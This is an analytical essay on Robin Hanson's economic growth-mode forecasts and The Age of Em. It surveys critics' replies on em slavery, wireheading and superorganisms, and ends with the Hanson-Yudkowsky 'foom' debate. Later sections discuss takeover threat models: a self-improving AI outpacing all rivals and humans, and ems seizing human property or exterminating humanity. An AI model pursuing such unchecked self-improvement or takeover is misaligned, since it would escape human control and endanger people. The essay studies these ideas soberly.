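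The series has 54 data points, but the forecast rests on three ratios, one of which isn't about an economy. The evidence for foragers is especially thin, because Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 B.C., about 10,000 people in two million B.C. and about half a million in 750,000 B.C. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he conceded that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

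His own forecasts also varied with the method. In June 1998 he told a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that the next doubling time might be from a month to four years. In the growth model of the same year, he cited a median forecast of one to two years, beginning around 2025, a date that has passed without such a change. Two years later his preferred variant gave a doubling time of about two weeks. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, another version of the paper's abstract mentions a doubling time "measured in days, not years", though Hanson wrote there that the data only weakly suggest it.

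Hanson tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the following century. The plain sum predicted a 35-fold rise in output, close to the actual 37-fold. But his preferred variant predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the full arrival of industry about forty years too late. He concluded that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates. The preferred variant's possible dates for the next transition included 1976 and 1996, as well as later ones such as 2072.

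The same data can also support a different account, in which growth accelerates roughly continuously instead of jumping between steady rates. Hanson compared his curve with the simplest accelerating one, a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2004, and found an average error of 10 percent for the hyperbola and 1.8 percent for his own. But his curve should fit better, because it had eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a later paper about the same data, complained that hardly anyone in this debate, Hanson included, measures fit systematically. The choice between the two accounts may matter less than it seems for the next hundred years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* compares Hanson's modes with a projection of smooth acceleration, and both imply a dramatic speed-up this century.

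The growth-mode argument gives some reason not to dismiss a very fast-growing economy out of hand, but it can't establish whether the doubling time would be two weeks or four years, or what would cause the change.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson considered what could cause faster economic growth. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a few percent of the economy, so even a miraculous improvement in one of them would do little for the total. Advanced nanotechnology would mainly make factories cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10 percent of American output. But wages were about two-thirds of all income, so replacing human labor could change the growth rate of the whole economy.

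Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without such an effect, and Hanson explained why by comparing tasks to a landscape partly covered by sea. Humans do the tasks on high ground best, and machines do the ones under the sea best. As machines improve, the water rises and some people lose work, but the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Cars, for example, ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers. But because an em would be about as good as a person at nearly everything, ems would flood a wide plateau of tasks at almost the same time, leaving little high ground.

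In the article he wrote that the economy might then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". He based this on past transitions, which sped up growth by 60 to 250 times. Those factors would shorten the article's 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. His shorter range fits the 6.3-year doubling time from his preferred variant.

### One invention and ordinary social science

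Hanson returned to ems at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes a single new technology, cheap emulation, and uses standard physics, engineering, economics and sociology to work out what to expect. He tries to be original only in the question he asks. Caplan called the result "hard social science fiction", in which the author keeps to the known laws of social science as writers of hard science fiction keep to those of physics.

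Philosophers and novelists had usually asked whether an em would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson called these questions fascinating and said he would ignore them. He also puts off judging whether the em world would be good. He first looks at what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, before turning to hopes and fears. He thinks people find this distasteful because, once they see something as a problem for society to solve, they discuss the consequences of failing only to frighten one another into trying harder.

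His main assumptions, apart from emulation itself, are these:

- Anyone with the hardware can copy an em and run it at different speeds.
- Nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, so engineers can only make small adjustments.
- Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems.
- Markets are competitive, regulation is light, and no worldwide authority limits copying.

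Hanson expects all this within about a century. In the *Introduction* to The Age of Em, he describes most of his conclusions as "educated and often weak guesses", and presents the scenario as a baseline that others can vary. Several of the guesses are stronger because they follow from his assumptions in one or two steps, while others need a long chain of analogies with people alive today.

### Clans, training and spurs

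Low wages follow most directly, for the reasons he gave in 1994. The same competition also means that a 10 percent advantage, which today might bring a somewhat better salary, would win the whole market. Suppose one lawyer's ems can each draft 1,100 contracts a year, another's can each draft 1,000, and each em costs $10,000 a year to run. Competition among the faster ems lowers the price of a contract to about $9.09, so a slower em earns about $9,090 a year and can't pay for her hardware.

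Hanson therefore expects most work to go to copies of the few people best suited to it. He calls all the copies of one human a clan, and guesses that the thousand most productive clans would earn most of the wages. Their members would be as exceptional as Olympic champions, billionaires and heads of state are now. But they would earn no premium, because an employer could have as many copies of the best lawyer as of the worst. Blue-collar and white-collar jobs would pay about the same, and firms that now economize on lawyers would hire more of them and fewer janitors. The concentration follows closely from cheap copying, but the figure of a thousand doesn't, and Hanson also considers a world with many more clans.

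Training would become cheap for the same reason. One em could spend twenty years learning a trade, and a firm could then spread the cost across a million copies of her. An em who planned a project could split into a team that already knew and agreed with the plan. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams that work well together and to retire them together. Children would be rare, since a few childhoods could supply the whole workforce. These children would resemble celebrities, because so many later copies would remember or study their early lives.

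Hanson also describes short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. An em who works eight hours a day needs hardware for all 24, so each hour of work takes three hours of running time. If she instead copies herself when fresh in the morning, and the copy works for eight hours and ends, the employer pays for little beyond the working hours. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Nobody remembers the work afterward, so spurs suit routine tasks from which there is nothing to learn. He expects spurs to do most of the work, often in tasks of about an hour, and to outnumber other ems at any moment.

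Spurs could also do things that no human worker can. A police spur could search someone's private files, report only whether it had found a crime, and then end, so its memory of everything else it saw would be lost.

The saving is simple arithmetic, but it is much less certain that people would go along with it. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a choice about what to remember, and he relies on selection to produce enough people who feel that way. A few such people probably exist, and his argument needs only a few. But someone who accepts the idea in the morning may change her mind at five o'clock, when she is the copy about to end. Selection would presumably favor people who stay calm even then, because it favors ems whose spurs do their jobs and end quietly. Hanson also lets the spur retire to a much slower speed instead of ending, which makes a change of mind matter less.

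### Speed, bodies and cities

Hanson assumes that running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, since the computer does twice the calculation. He expects this to hold from a million times slower than human speed to a million times faster. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a human and would experience a century-long career in some 37 days. If the economy doubled every month, it would seem to that em to double about every 83 years, which is slow by modern standards. Ems would therefore see their world as stable and rarely need to retrain.

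Distance would matter much more to ems than to humans. A light signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometers and back. To a typical em, who runs a thousand times faster than a human, this would feel like a tenth of a second, about the shortest delay she can notice in a conversation. So typical ems could meet in virtual reality without noticeable lag only if their computers were within about 15 kilometers of each other. Ems who run a million times faster than humans would have to be within 15 meters.

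Hanson puts the em world in a few extremely dense cities. People already gather in cities to be near one another, and in em cities virtual meetings would remove most of the traffic that limits growth. Heat would be the main constraint. He pictures towers filled about half with racks of computers and half with pipes that bring in iced water and carry it away nearly boiling. To ems, the city could look like anything they liked, such as sunlit spires and green boulevards.

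Most ems would work in virtual offices. Those who handled physical objects would have bodies scaled to their speed, because a faster mind needs a body that can move its limbs in proportionally less time. At a thousand times human speed, a natural-feeling body would be about two millimeters tall. In 1994 Hanson calculated that an em running at 260 times human speed would need a body seven millimeters tall that used about 16 watts, and would "glow like Tinkerbell".

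If ems are possible, these conclusions about speed and distance are among the firmest in the book, because they depend on physics and costs. Hanson estimates the typical speed, a thousand times human speed, partly by weighing the cost of delays against the value of a career that ends before the job changes.

Hanson's figure for how fast the whole economy would grow is less secure. He estimates that it would double every month or so, or even faster. He bases this on the historical pattern and on how long a factory today takes to produce its own weight in goods, which is a matter of weeks. If machines can make both the factories and the workers, he argues, the economy could double about that fast. But an actual economy would also have to expand its mines, power stations and ports at that rate. He thinks the history of earlier growth modes suggests that the era would last only a year or two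 before something else replaced it, though a typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

He also finds a pattern in community size across the same few eras. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50 people, farmers in communities of roughly 500 to 2,000, and industrial workers in urban regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Each number is very roughly the square of the one before, so the next should be about a trillion. He calls the pattern "simple if mysterious", and it is weak evidence because it rests on three cases and has no explanation.

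### Work, status and government

The typical em would be a workaholic who worked perhaps 12 subjective hours a day. She would have between 50 and a few hundred years of experience, since productivity would peak late in a mind that never fell ill. She wouldn't go hungry, feel cold or have to clean, and her limited leisure would be spectacular. She would remember more leisure than most ems ever had, because firms would copy people who had recently rested.

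Status would depend largely on speed, with faster ems ranking higher. A boss who runs eight times as fast as her staff can hold eight meetings in what feels to her staff like an hour, so firms would gain by speeding up managers and letting each one supervise more people. Hanson expects speeds to fall into distinct classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below, because ems can talk comfortably only with others at the same speed. Each class would develop its own culture.

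Giving each em one vote would fail, because a clan could run a thousand copies at a thousandth of the speed for the price of one fast em and win elections. Weighting votes by speed would remove this advantage, but officials would need to monitor how fast everyone was running. Hanson also expects some clans and cities to govern themselves with decision markets, choosing policies that traders think will raise profits or long-term influence. He had spent twenty years failing to interest human organizations in these markets. He argues that stronger competition in the em world would favor whichever institutions worked best, which would include decision markets only if they do work best.

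The forecasts about character and belief are looser still. Hanson expects ems to have more of the traits that go with high productivity among people today, such as being married, religious, conscientious, extraverted and an early riser. But a tendency across millions of people is weak evidence about a particular thousand at the extreme, and a firm picking the best programmer in the world wouldn't care whether he was religious.

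He also reasons that poor farming societies valued hierarchy, religion and hard work more than rich industrial ones do, so ems, being poor, would move back toward farmers' values. The argument depends on ems being poor in the way farmers were, but the reviewer at Bayesian Investor (2016) thought one could just as well call them rich people with high living costs. An em who has never been hungry or ill, and who spends her evenings in a palace, may not feel the pressures that shaped a medieval peasant. Hanson's forecasts about gender, swearing and group singing depend on similar comparisons. Even if ten independent guesses each had a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be less than 3 percent. Hanson argues in his defense that a detailed, consistent scenario gives other people something definite to correct.

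### Retirement and death

Hanson expects minds to grow less flexible with experience, as other complex systems do, so that after a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger copies. It could then stop running or retire to a slower speed. Cost falls in proportion to speed, so if a human-speed em costs $1,250 a year, one running at a thousandth of that speed costs $1.25. A retiree could keep running for as long as the em civilization lasted.

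Ems could save a backup of themselves every few minutes of their own time, so an accident would erase only their most recent memories. They would fear mind theft more. A thief with a copy of someone's mind could torture it, enslave it, read its secrets, sell its skills, and copy it without limit. Hanson therefore expects ems to spend heavily on security and to find this crime especially horrifying. That seems one of the safer predictions about their feelings, since it assumes no change in human nature.

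Hanson concludes that being an em would seem good to most ems. They would remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for and succeeding many times against the odds. Selection makes this likely, since the clans that multiplied would be those whose members wanted to go on living and working. It also makes their testimony hard to use as evidence that their world was good, because people who felt otherwise would have left few copies.

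### What would happen to humans

Hanson admits that he gives biological humans little space in the book, and he thinks their fate is harder to predict because they would be marginal. They could no longer earn a living from work and would live mostly on returns from investments in the em economy, away from the hot, crowded cities. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink, but their total wealth would grow very fast. For example, $1,000 in assets that doubled every month along with the economy would be worth about $4.1 million after a year.

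Anyone without assets would get none of the new wealth. In 1994 Hanson advised readers to own things other than their ability to work, such as mutual funds, and suggested that financial firms let people trade part of their future wages for such investments. He recognized that many people wouldn't prepare and would then demand help from politicians. He preferred a tax on ems and their copying to a ban, because a tax would leave the new wealth to be shared. In a footnote he observed that, counted per head, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

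He opposed delay because ems could arrive gradually or suddenly, depending on which technology comes last. Emulation needs cheap computers, good brain scans and accurate models of brain cells. If computers come last, everyone can see ems coming and many people can take part as prices fall. If the cell models come last, the computers will already be cheap, and ems could appear suddenly, with a few early clans taking most of the jobs. In the book, Hanson therefore recommends speeding up research on cell models.

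Humans would depend on the law for their physical safety. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that short people don't conspire to kill tall ones, because the two groups live and trade together and any group that started killing might be next. For that reason he wanted ems to use the same banks, courts and markets as humans, and he thought enslaving them would be especially unwise. His case is stronger for ems that run at roughly human speed than for the typical em of the book, which would have to uphold the law for a thousand years of its own time to protect a human's savings for one calendar year. Typical ems would have one good reason to do so, because nearly all of them could expect to retire to a slower speed and depend on the same law.

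## 2016 onward: how reviewers judged The Age of Em

Most people who heard about Hanson's book found it too weird, but the technology enthusiasts who reviewed it wanted it to be weirder. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson complained that the people who found it too weird mostly kept quiet, and that many who had meant to cover the book changed their minds once they saw what it was about. He therefore thanked Bryan Caplan, his close friend and colleague at George Mason, for attacking it in public.

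In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson searched the first ten or so reviews for experts who had caught mistakes in their own fields. Newspaper reviewers offered few such corrections. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times found it old-fashioned to forecast that male ems would prefer youthful looks in partners and female ems wealth and status, and Hanson replied by pointing to the research he had cited. The more serious objections came from people who already knew his work.

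Some reviewers thought the scenario unlikely. Others accepted it but denied that Hanson's conclusions followed, and some thought the outcome would be horrifying. Hanson assumes cheap emulation and applies mainstream social science to it. This method helps him defend his conclusions, at least where researchers have studied something similar, but it can't help him show that ems will arrive or that their world would be good.

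### Would it ever happen?

In *Book Review*, which runs to about 9,000 words, Scott Alexander highly recommended the book but doubted that ems would arrive before other kinds of AI. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At 5 percent every twenty years, reaching human ability would take 400 years. Alexander pointed out that researchers answering published surveys generally expected human-level AI in under fifty years. Hanson had set these surveys aside, yet he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists for his view that emulation would take about a century and, as far as Alexander could tell, hadn't asked any neuroscientists.

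Alexander also thought that copying biology was usually the harder route, since engineers had built cars without imitating muscle and aircraft without flapping wings. In 2016, researchers on the leading project to emulate a nematode, a worm with about 300 neurons, were reluctant to claim that their model behaved like one. Progress in AI since then has strengthened his case.

In the book, Hanson mocked the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself as a comic-book plot. Alexander replied that the em world was closer to science fiction because it keeps recognizable people at its center. The starfighters in Star Wars have human pilots because audiences want human heroes, but by 2016 real air forces were already moving away from human pilots.

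The physicist Richard Jones doubted that emulation would be possible any time soon. Programmers can ignore the physics of a computer chip because its designers made each transistor behave as a clean 0 or 1. Brains evolved without designers, so Jones expected that an emulation would have to model them down to the molecules. Hanson replied that brain scientists do find familiar design principles in the brain, which is a reason to doubt Jones's argument but does little to defend the whole project. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the standard technical report on emulation, reviewed the book on aleph.se in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He thought there were fairly strong arguments for emulation and that Hanson had spent too little effort on them, but he predicted that the book would become a classic.

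Sandberg was more interested in how Hanson had built the scenario. Planners usually write several scenarios, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Hanson wrote one, choosing the most likely option at each step, or the simplest to analyze when several seemed about equally likely. He puts the chance of that exact future at much less than one in a thousand. But he expects the analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 percent of future situations if his assumptions hold, and to at least 10 percent overall. If the analysis were useless when his assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one-in-three chance that they hold.

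A claim that the book is useful would be hard to check, since a reader can nearly always find something useful in a book this varied. Sandberg suggested looking for the smallest changes in the book's assumptions that would transform the outcome, for example by making individual lives precious again.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thought the book valuable even if its scenario had much less than a 50% chance of happening. He most doubted that intelligence would stay so hard to understand that ems could work for many subjective centuries before anyone built an AI from scratch. He also found Hanson too conservative, because he stops before the later eras when stranger minds might dominate. McCluskey noted that Hanson gave no advice in his analysis on what to do if superintelligent software posed even a modest chance of disaster.

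Tyler Cowen (2016), in *The Age of Em, by Robin Hanson*, avoided the question of odds and called the book "Straussian commentary" on the present. The term refers to the philosopher Leo Strauss, who taught that great writers often hide their real views between the lines. On this reading, Hanson is describing us, slightly altered, so that we notice how strange our lives are and how much we deceive ourselves about them. Cowen also saw a satire on social science, and a theology in which a world of copying and competition shows that God is not fully benevolent. His reading suits some of the book, such as the ems who are content because their discontented rivals left few copies. But Hanson offers the book as a forecast, and readers who take it as allegory cannot count mistaken predictions against it.

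### Do the conclusions follow?

Hanson cites a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins as a successful long-range forecast. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat right. Watkins had expected peas as large as beets and an English alphabet that had dropped C, X and Q as inefficient. Alexander saw the same reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition would push ems toward the best institutions, including prediction markets.

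On Econlib, Caplan accepted for the sake of argument that emulation was possible, but attacked the forecast that an em economy would double every month. Hanson had based the forecast on the history of growth modes and on a 3D printer that could make about half its own parts in three days. He reasoned that the printer could copy itself in a week if the other parts took as long to make, and in five weeks if they took ten times as long. Caplan answered that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce minerals, and that almost all fantastic claims are false.

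Hanson replied that a skeptic could have said the same before farming or industry. He argued that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to try. Caplan answered that a faster-growing economy meets more obstacles, and sooner, so overcoming a few in the past proves little. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that the economy would double monthly, even if ems arrived. He predicted that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth would agree.

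Caplan has the better argument about whether the economy would double every month, because the parts a printer can't make, such as motors and chips, come from factories that take years to build. But he claims too much. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he wrote that the world economy would never double even in a year, and on Econlib he said he would be amazed if ems doubled its present growth rate. Hanson's 1998 growth model gave 45 percent a year. Sandberg thought the economic case for radical growth fairly robust, whether the workers were ems or AI. Neither Hanson nor Caplan said much about growth rates between a few percent a year and a doubling every month.

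### Docile ems

Caplan's most damaging objection, if he is right, concerns who would become an em. Hanson expects employers to copy very few people, but he predicts how ems would behave from how humans usually behave. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't choose the most robot-like people available, workaholics with little personal life who never complain. If they did, he thought, most of Hanson's details about em society would be the opposite of the truth.

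Caplan expects most ems to be, in effect, slaves with little human personality. He argues that people evolved to sympathize with other humans because it helped them cooperate, so most people would not regard software as human, and neither would their courts. At first, humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no law or moral feeling to restrain them, they would do whatever was most profitable.

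He thinks enslaving ems would be profitable because copying would let owners tell a lazy slave from a weak one, which they usually can't do. An owner who threatens to kill everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine-tenths of the workforce, so past owners often mixed punishments with rewards. But an em's owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieved, and threaten every later copy with pain for doing worse. Choosing docile people to scan would save owners the effort of frightening the ems and make rebellion unlikely, so slavery would survive as the em economy grew.

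Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* by reviewing what economists know about the subject. Total control over a slave's actions, enforced by pain, suited work such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. Owners who wanted complex work usually let slaves make more of their own decisions and keep some of their earnings. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks debt or an ordinary wage would serve employers about as well as slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argued that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the people scanned must either expect good treatment or be murdered.

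Hanson's review was hasty in places. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen wrote that some of its statements were wrong. One he quoted was that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. Hanson had put the slave share of the American South's population at about 10 percent, but in 1860 it was nearly a third. Hanson also reported finding no data on whether buyers valued docility, but he cited prices showing that they paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which is close to what Caplan meant.

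Hanson and Caplan agreed that competition would favor the most productive arrangement, but disagreed about whether terror is productive. Hanson wanted to reason from the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't docile and don't work under threat of pain. Caplan objected that research on motivation covers workers who can quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists as a counterexample, since they worked under threat of execution and built the bomb quickly. That is only one case, but Hanson had no data on workers who can't leave, do difficult jobs and have abilities their owner has measured exactly, so mainstream social science can't settle the point for him.

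Hanson's own scenario partly supports both sides on whether ems would be enslaved. Spurs, the short-lived copies, do most of the work, and an owner could easily time their routine tasks on test copies and punish any that fell short. But slavery would save very little money. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan argued that modern slaves would earn their owners far more than free workers do, because a free worker can threaten to quit. An em who quits, however, is easy to replace with a copy. McCluskey had asked whether em wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and a reply under the review, evidently Hanson's, gave a guess of about 10 percent. At that rate, a free em who costs $1,250 a year to run would earn $1,375, so enslaving her would save an owner at most $125 a year, less the cost of guarding her. Slavery would therefore spread only if fear made ems work better.

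In his last reply, *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson reasoned that owners would insist on extreme docility only if rebellions were frequent and costly. In that case, either the rebellions or the loss of the more creative workers would put slavery at a disadvantage.

To see how much of the book depended on this dispute, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan had estimated that at least 90 percent of the details were wrong, and lowered this to 80 percent after checking. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 quotations Caplan had picked, mostly as misreadings or quibbles. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 disagreements followed from his belief that ems would be robot-like and so, for example, would never disagree with one another or need to make excuses. Without those six, the share falls to about 31 percent.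 The audit measured Caplan's agreement rather than the book's accuracy, but it shows how many of Hanson's social forecasts depend on ems having ordinary personalities.

### Would humans survive?

Caplan thought that if ems did resemble ordinary people, the danger to biological humans would be far greater, because ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk over a year of 100 generations would be around 40 percent. Hanson's typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so a year holds only about forty generations of 25 years. The risk then falls to 18 percent, which is still high for people hoping to live on their investments.

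Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He and Caplan debated the book at the Soho Forum in New York in October 2016. Afterward Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson gave a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant 30 percent at most.

The yearly figure depends on a 0.5 percent chance that Caplan chose for illustration, and on the risk staying the same in every generation. Caplan expected the risk to rise as ems came to see themselves as a separate people. Hanson's point that ems themselves expect to retire is a reason to think it would stay low.

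*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), written six years before the book, describes another way ems might become unlike an ordinary population. Shulman argued that selection would favor "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Like Hanson's spurs, a fresh copy of a member saved at its sharpest moment could do each short task and then end, which Shulman thought might multiply output severalfold. The group could also try new training methods or brain adjustments on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. When wages barely cover costs, even a modest advantage would drive ems who cared about their own survival out of the market.

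Such a group could also trust its own members. It could test one saved copy thoroughly, staff an army or police force with duplicates, and replace them before their loyalties drifted. Two rival superorganisms might use joint inspection teams to enforce a treaty, which could stop a dangerous race to alter minds, but the same methods could also support a permanent tyranny.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that organisms and small teams often share values closely, but nations don't, because keeping values the same gets harder as a group grows. A clan that always went back to one saved copy would lose what its other copies had learned in different jobs. Property and contracts could supply most of the same benefits, since an em could agree before her creation on when her life would end.

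By 2016 Hanson's own forecast included clans of copies and spurs who end willingly, so he accepted much of what Shulman had said about work. He still disagreed with Shulman about how large a group could act as one. The size matters because Hanson's hope for human safety depends on ems needing the same courts and banks that humans use. A small clan would need courts to deal with its neighbors, but a superorganism that ran a whole country could do without them.

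### An economy with nobody in it

Hanson was surprised that Caplan, a libertarian, shared Alexander's fear that competition tends to turn into hell unless something such as moral feeling restrains it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had described two versions of that hell in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, uploaded people rent arithmetic and then language skills from specialists, and finally pay other software to run their personal lives. Those who still do these things for themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy may consist entirely of unconscious modules, with great wealth and nobody to enjoy it. In the other version, workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive labor. Bostrom wanted to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to produce things we value, and he didn't predict either outcome.

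Alexander's version, inspired by the writer Nick Land, starts with a company that makes car batteries. Its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive children to soccer practice. In the scenario, robots replace the workers, and software replaces the inventor and the chief executive. Algorithm-run banks then replace the shareholders, and the only customers left are trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies. This "ascended economy" could keep growing, and even spread to other worlds, without doing anyone any good. Alexander thought the world of Hanson's ems was partway to such an economy.

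Hanson assumes that engineers could make only small adjustments to ems, but Alexander thought small ones would be enough to change what ems want. Existing drugs can reduce sexual desire and sharpen concentration. An em has no body to suffer side effects, and if an adjustment goes wrong, its employer can restore a backup. Alexander worried most about "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centers. An employer who controlled this stimulation could make an em want nothing but the task in hand.

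In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that such workers would lose out to more human ones. People who take breaks get more done, he argued, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems. Colleagues who build alliances often beat those who only finish the next task, and love and sex help people form alliances. These traits survived because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thought adapting them made more sense than discarding them. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays while working a demanding job as a psychiatrist, seemed to value only people's leisure.

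The evidence about breaks is a good answer to the claim that ems would never rest. The remark about leisure is unfair, because Alexander objected to workers who were unable to think of anything else, not to people who work hard by choice. Hanson also did not address the control of reward centers. His evidence comes from whole human minds, so it reveals little about Bostrom's separate modules, which might not need breaks. When a commenter on Caplan's review suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this. But Alexander and Shulman both pointed out that ems would be ideal subjects for finding out. Hanson offered no long-term assurances, and he expects the em era to last only a year or two, so much of what Alexander feared could happen after the period the book covers.

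Alexander soon weakened his own argument. In *Ascended Economy?*, he reasoned that the economy would still rest on human wants, because the first companies must sell to humans, the next must sell to those companies, and so on. Humans would also be the final shareholders. It would take an accident for a steel company and a mining-robot company to end up trading only with each other. He still worried that if each of a hundred layers of companies slightly misread the one below it, the top layer could serve nobody. He also expected governments to have great trouble regulating companies that existed only as software.

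He granted that the em world would be hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, since most ems would be happy. But he pointed out that Brave New World also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment. He was prepared to defend his own values, though he considered them "provincial and arbitrary".

Caplan thinks the value of em lives depends on whether ems are conscious, and he doubts they would be. He wrote that unconscious ems would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder", and that a world of enslaved ems and rich, safe humans would then be a great outcome. The same forecast describes the enslavement of trillions of people if ems are conscious.

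Hanson had said he would leave such questions alone. Caplan thought he had quietly taken a side, because only about 2 percent of the book concerned biological humans, and an author with no opinion would have given them half. Hanson replied that a readable book has to use ordinary words for people when it describes ems, and that very little happens to humans during the em era. Caplan found that last point bizarre, since humans would become immensely rich and idle almost overnight. He thought the era's year or two was too short for their religions or birth rates to change much, but that so large a windfall would certainly cause political upheaval.

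David Lorimer warned, in *books in brief* (2016), that some readers would balk at the assumption that the brain is the mind. Most of the book doesn't depend on that assumption, because Hanson's forecasts about wages, cities and growth only require ems to behave like people. But when he suggests that most ems would find their lives worth living, he assumes they are conscious, and social science can't determine whether they are.

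## 2008 to 2026: would emulated brains or other AI come first?

The em scenario needs cheap emulation to arrive while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. If engineers reach human-level AI by another route first, employers will already have software workers, and ems will find few jobs left. In Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), Peter McCluskey counted the assumption that ems come first among the most important in *The Age of Em*. Hanson had been arguing about how human-level AI would arrive since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias.

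### The foom debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the 2008 posts, guest contributions by James Miller and Carl Shulman, and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to change the world enormously, probably within a century, but they disagreed about whether one project would end up in control of the result.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a program that is good at designing AI programs. It improves its own code, and the improved version finds improvements that the earlier one would have missed. Whether the process continues depends on how much each improvement yields. Yudkowsky compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. In that reactor the average was about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two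 minutes.

He thought the history of the brain showed that the yield could be high. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only people build cities. Evolution produced the difference in a few million years, a short time by its standards. So a modest change in how a mind works may produce a huge change in what it can do.

Another of his examples concerned engineers who run on the chips they design. Suppose the first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that takes four and a half. The total, 18 + 9 + 4.5 + …, never exceeds 36 months, so speed would grow without limit in three years. This assumes that only the engineers' thinking time delays the next chip, but a real company also has to build factories and test the chips.

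Yudkowsky concluded that one project's AI might go from unremarkable to far beyond all human researchers in weeks or even hours. Rivals would have no time to copy it, so the AI would decide the future according to whatever goals its builders had given it.

Hanson answered that economies are already full of tools that help make better tools, and that such loops rarely let one group get far ahead of everyone else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and an early form of linked documents. Engelbart planned for the team to use its own inventions to work better and so invent faster. The team was brilliant, but it didn't take over the computer industry. Other people copied its best ideas and improved on them.

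Hanson pictured thousands of projects, each making part of what an intelligent system needs and buying the rest from the others. A project that tried to make everything itself would have to improve faster than all the others combined, while one that traded would pass some of its gains to its partners. He also thought a capable mind consists mostly of an enormous store of particular knowledge, which takes many people a long time to gather, and that clever general designs matter less.

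Emulation fitted this picture well because it needs no breakthrough in the theory of intelligence, and many firms could rent scanned workers at about the same time. Hanson expected the resulting economy to double every few weeks or months, with the gains spread among many owners. Yudkowsky expected hand-built AI to arrive first and one project to keep the gains.

### Past trends and inner workings

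Each man thought the other was reasoning badly. Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already tested on many cases, such as growth rates, trade and the spread of inventions. He used his growth modes to estimate when and how fast a new era might begin, and the earlier ones to estimate how widely it would be shared. Britain industrialized first, for example, but other countries soon followed, and it never owned most of the new economy. Hanson distrusted concepts invented to describe a single event that hasn't happened.

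Yudkowsky replied that people with roughly the same kind of brain had produced all of Hanson's trends since the invention of farming, so a curve fitted to their achievements was little help in predicting what would happen once the brain itself changed. He wanted to ask what a self-improving program would do next, and he thought Hanson's conclusion depended mostly on the choice of past events to compare such a program with.

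Both objections are sound. Hanson's method can't predict the effect of changing something that stayed constant throughout the data. Yudkowsky's method depends on how much each improvement yields, which nobody had measured, and a small error in that number changes the prediction from an intelligence explosion to progress that stalls.

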